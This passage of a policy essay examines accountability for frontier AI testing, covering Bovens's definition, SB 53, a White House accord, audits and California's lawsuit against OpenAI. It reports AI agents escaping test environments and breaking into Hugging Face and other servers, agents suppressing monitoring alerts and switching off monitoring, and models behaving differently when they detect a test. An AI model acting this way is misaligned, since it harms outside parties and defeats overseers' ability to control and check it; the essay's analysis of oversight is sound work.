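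On the present evidence, the less favourable interpretation fits the export controls better, but the accord is too new and too mild to show much about any kind of pressure. One case is not enough to establish a pattern, and the government may have had classified reasons for treating Anthropic as it did.

The administration could fix part of the problem without a new law. It could publish the August framework with the classified tests removed, and explain what kind of flaw would lead it to restrict a model and how a company could get the restriction lifted. It could also promise not to impose export controls on a developer for reporting a flaw, as long as the developer reports it promptly and fixes it. These steps would give companies a much better reason to accept the tests.

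## Who can be held to account under a voluntary scheme?

Accountability requires more than a government pressuring an AI company into giving way, which can happen without either of them explaining its decisions in public. In Mark Bovens's influential definition, from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), accountability is a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

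### Bovens's test

Bovens was writing about the European Union when people used "accountability" for almost anything good about government. He wanted a meaning narrow enough for researchers to check whether a particular arrangement counted as accountability. The forum can be an institution, such as a court, parliament or audit office, or one person, such as a minister or journalist.

The actor must be under some obligation to explain. A company that publishes a safety report whenever it likes is being transparent, but Bovens would not call that accountability, because no particular body examines the report and questions the company about it. The obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as when an organisation volunteers for an audit, so a voluntary scheme can in principle meet this requirement.

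Bovens included informal consequences such as damaging publicity, as well as fines and vetoes. The actor need not suffer any of them, but they have to be possible, or the actor is merely handing over information. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applied this test to several ways of governing AI and rated the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong. Manufacturers submit evidence before they sell a device, and the agency publishes summaries of its decisions. Advisory committees and Congress can ask questions, and the agency can order a recall. The rating is one analyst's judgement. Most of the roughly 1,250 authorised devices are also narrow systems that reviewers can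 still assess, so they are much easier to oversee than a frontier model.

The table applies the same elements to three arrangements for frontier AI.

| Element | Evaluation agreement | White House accord | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | The company answers to the institute | The company answers to an auditor it hires and a committee of its board | A large developer answers to the attorney general and, if he sues, a court |
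| Duty to explain | Within the negotiated terms, for as long as the company takes part | A promise that Trump called "morally binding" | A legal duty to publish a framework and report on risks |
| Questioning | Strong, because experts can test the model and meet the people who built it | Depends on what the company lets the auditor see | Little, unless the attorney general investigates |
| Judgement | The institute's findings, which it may not publish | The auditor's report and the committee's review of it | A court ruling |
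| Consequences | Bad publicity, if the findings come out | The board could discipline managers; the government has announced no penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |

The evaluation agreement provides well for questioning a company but poorly for imposing consequences, while SB 53 does nearly the opposite. The accord formally has all the elements of accountability, since a board committee can question and dismiss a chief executive. But this accountability is internal to the company, and the directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its owners, who may want an early release as much as the managers do.

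Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). If the attorney general is too busy or doubts the case would succeed, the company never has to defend its conduct in court under that law.

### Who questions the institute?

An institute holds the companies it tests to account, but it also has to answer for its own work. It spends public money and decides which risks to look for, so elected officials need to be able to ask whether it does its job well and impartially.

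AI safety institutes depend on companies for access, which gives them a reason not to annoy those companies and makes it harder to hold them to account. Private evaluators have the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually give outsiders non-public access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

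Staff also move between the institutes and the companies. Collin Burns, the administration's first choice to lead the US institute in 2026, had been a researcher at both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Mitchell's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. The Commerce Department chose Chris Fall for the job while Burns was still onboarding, so Burns had almost no chance to favour a former employer.

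Banning institutes from hiring people from AI companies would probably do more harm than good, because few people elsewhere have worked on frontier models. The greater risk may come after hiring, if an official hopes to work for a company whose model is awaiting a test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that private auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from an AI company. Institutes could adopt the same rules. But a long cooling-off period would make recruiting harder, and the US institute's budget is too small to easily compensate people for a year out of the industry.

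Secret results are a more immediate problem now that the US institute has stopped publishing its model reviews. According to Mitchell, Anthropic announced around the time of the export-control dispute in June that the institute's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's account may be accurate, but it came from the company being tested, and the public had no published test to compare it with. If a company quotes an institute's findings to defend itself, the institute should be free to publish at least a summary of them.

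### The White House and the US institute

The request that the institute's staff report informally to a White House office raises a different concern about independence. Two former officials described the request to the Associated Press (AP) anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, according to the article that ABC News carried on 8 November. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP she hoped "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" would do this kind of work.

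The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership. The statement neither confirmed nor denied the request, and it did not promise that political staff would not interfere with the institute's findings.

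Under a related plan, three of the institute's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. According to Reuters, an administration official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This is a reasonable argument, because test results are of little use if policymakers never hear about them.

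An informal reporting line is harder to defend than a formal one. Kratsios and Cairncross hold posts that require Senate confirmation, and Congress could question them about a test if they were officially in charge of it. If the Commerce Secretary is formally responsible while someone in the White House gives the instructions, each can refer questions to the other. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but outsiders have no good way to check while the institute publishes nothing.

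One member of Congress has tried to hold the institute to account. On 13 August, the Democratic Representative Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department about reports that the White House had ousted Burns and Fall and that the institute had removed some of its documents. In the *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026), he also complained that the institute had refused to publish findings on how Chinese AI models manipulate content. Mitchell and the AP reported that Fall resigned, so it is unclear whether he left by choice.

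Khanna asked for answers by 1 September. A letter from a member of the minority party has little force. But a committee majority can issue subpoenas, and the Democrats will have that majority from January 2027.

The British institute is part of a government department, so a minister has to answer for it in Parliament. It was also much more open about its July cyber test. But it wrote the report on that test itself, and an outside investigator might have been more critical of its decision to leave the internet connection open.

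### What an injured outsider can do

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a small company's server. The company has no rights under an evaluation agreement between the developer and an institute, because it did not sign the agreement, and it cannot demand the test results. It can report a possible breach of SB 53 to the attorney general but cannot sue under the law's penalty section.

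A developer's employees have slightly more protection. If their employer retaliates against them for raising a serious danger, they can sue, but they can win only an injunction and their legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before the bill passed, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. An outside tester who sees something alarming may therefore have less protection than an employee.

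The small company therefore has to rely on the general law. To win a negligence case, it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused its loss. A public promise can help show a lack of reasonable care. If the developer promised in its safety framework that staff would monitor every test, and nobody monitored this one, a judge may conclude that the developer knew what precautions it should have taken.

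California's legislature used similar language in SB 53, declaring that collective safety would depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks (reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A plaintiff could quote this, but a statement of legislative intent does not by itself create a right to sue.

A victim who sues has to trace the attack to a particular model, and the developer usually holds the records that would prove the link. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses, such as a week's lost sales, when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. A small firm may also decide that a lawsuit would cost more than the break-in did.

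Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, misrepresentation and strict liability, which can make a company pay for a defective product without proof that it was careless. The lawsuit names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida attorney general's office accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. But the case concerns people who used ChatGPT, so it may not settle what a developer owes to a stranger attacked by an unreleased model.

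Consumer protection law can attach a legal penalty to a voluntary commitment. Most American states prohibit deceptive business practices, so a company that falsely tells customers it tests its models for a month before release may be penalised for deceiving them, even if no law requires the testing.

Any penalty depends on what the developer promised, and courts tend to excuse vague boasts about taking safety seriously. Private plaintiffs under California's Unfair Competition Law must also have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. A customer who bought a product because of a false assurance might qualify, but the owner of the hacked server would find it much harder, since they may never have read the developer's promises.

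### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The title page does not cite SB 53, California's law for frontier AI models.

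Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It says it learned that it had lost control of them only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

Bonta also objects that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing. Removing them is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, because government institutes also ask for models without safeguards. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI tested these models in an environment they could escape and did not monitor them closely enough.

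The nuisance claim matters because most of the people harmed were not OpenAI's customers, so a claim that OpenAI misled its own customers would poorly fit their situation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customer data or products, while Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets.

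OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He added that OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

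Anthropic's models and the UK institute's tests also caused real intrusions that summer. If nobody in the field knew how to contain such agents, it is harder to call one company unreasonable. The incidents at other laboratories are a weaker answer to the claim about misleading statements, because OpenAI's assurances were about its own monitoring. A company that knows the whole industry has a problem can say so, or at least not promise constant oversight.

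The claim of transparency is more doubtful. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the others may have been trivial, or the two counts may define an incident differently. Still, OpenAI seems to have acknowledged about three times as many incidents in a legal investigation as it had disclosed voluntarily.

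Even the investigation had limited success. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quoted Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations, but if they are true, it held back information even when the law required it to answer, and a court may now have to order it to hand over more.

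Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return any money it obtained improperly and give up the profits. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the penalty would be $500 million.

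The title of California's complaint refers to civil penalties and court orders, although Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state was seeking "monetary damages", which normally compensate a victim. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover its cleanup costs.

Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly cite the suit as evidence that AI companies already answer to the law. Britain's AI minister argued similarly when he said he preferred to enforce existing law after a release. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a judgement could take years. By then OpenAI will have replaced the models involved several times, although a court order could still make its later tests safer.

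### What secrecy protects

Secrecy can keep dangerous details from criminals and make companies more willing to show an institute their unfinished safeguards. The California suit gives companies another reason for secrecy, because Bonta used OpenAI's own publications against the company. According to Boone, he cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cited its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both were useful to publish, but a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to keep such results private or not do the research at all.

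Courts and legislators can reduce this problem by treating quick disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty. They should not excuse the conduct itself, because a company could then attack other people's servers and escape the consequences by publicly admitting it.

Binding law can keep safety information secret too. SB 53 exempts incident reports, employees' reports and assessments of risks from developers' internal use of their models from California's public records law, according to the digest published by CalMatters. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish the internal-use assessments.

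A public body can also have legal authority and still be unable to check what it is told. Rost described how Wisconsin's Supreme Court dealt with COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court could not verify the program's method, which was a trade secret. It allowed judges to use the program but not to let it determine a sentence. For frontier AI, an office with a strict statute and no technical staff might learn less than the UK institute does from voluntary testing.

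Under Bovens's definition, the forum does not have to be the general public, so dangerous details could stay secret without a loss of accountability. Legislative committees in Britain and the United States question intelligence agencies in private about matters the public never sees. A similar committee, or a regulator with security clearance, could read an institute's full report on a model and ask the company how it had responded. The public would have to trust that committee or regulator, but would no longer have to rely on the company alone.

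### What an independent auditor could add

An auditor can check claims that a committee or a court lacks the time and skill to investigate. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's claims about safety and security. The auditor also compares the company's systems and practices with relevant standards, and has deep, secure access to information the company does not publish.

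This kind of audit would cover more than an institute's test of one model. The auditor would look at internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions, read governance records, and interview staff. Before July, an auditor could have asked OpenAI who was watching its test agents, information that a model's score on a biology test doesn't provide.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information and examines the company's risks as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant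 deception by the company.

An audit also goes out of date, because a company can change a model or its safeguards within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. They propose combining periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra checks after a major release or incident. A yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require from 2028, could miss several models.

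To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement and urge research into other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms. This body would follow government-approved standards and could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or would benefit from more demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. Their experience is why the proposal is so specific. Their employers' potential gain doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether government testers could do some of the work equally well or more cheaply.

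Rost pointed out that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem of models behaving differently when they detect a test. An honest auditor could therefore correctly report that the company followed every procedure and still be wrong about what the model would do.

A correct finding changes nothing unless someone acts on it. When accountants report a problem in a company's books, lenders can refuse a loan, shareholders can sell and a securities regulator can open a case. Brundage and colleagues want insurers and government buyers to create similar pressure on AI companies, but customers have little reason to act on a danger to strangers, so a public authority may have to intervene.

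A board that oversees auditors would not be enough to hold developers to account, because it would have power only over audit firms. If a competent auditor reported that a developer could not contain its agents, and the developer kept testing them, the auditor would have done nothing wrong and the board would have nobody to discipline. SB 53 does little to solve this problem. The version of the bill that Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) examined had a section on independent third-party audits, but the final law does not require them.

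The White House accord has the same gap. It does not require anyone to tell the government if a company's board committee ignores a serious warning from the auditor. The simplest improvement would be to send the auditor's full report to a public body and the board at the same time, and to give that body the power to order a fix or stop the testing until the company makes one.
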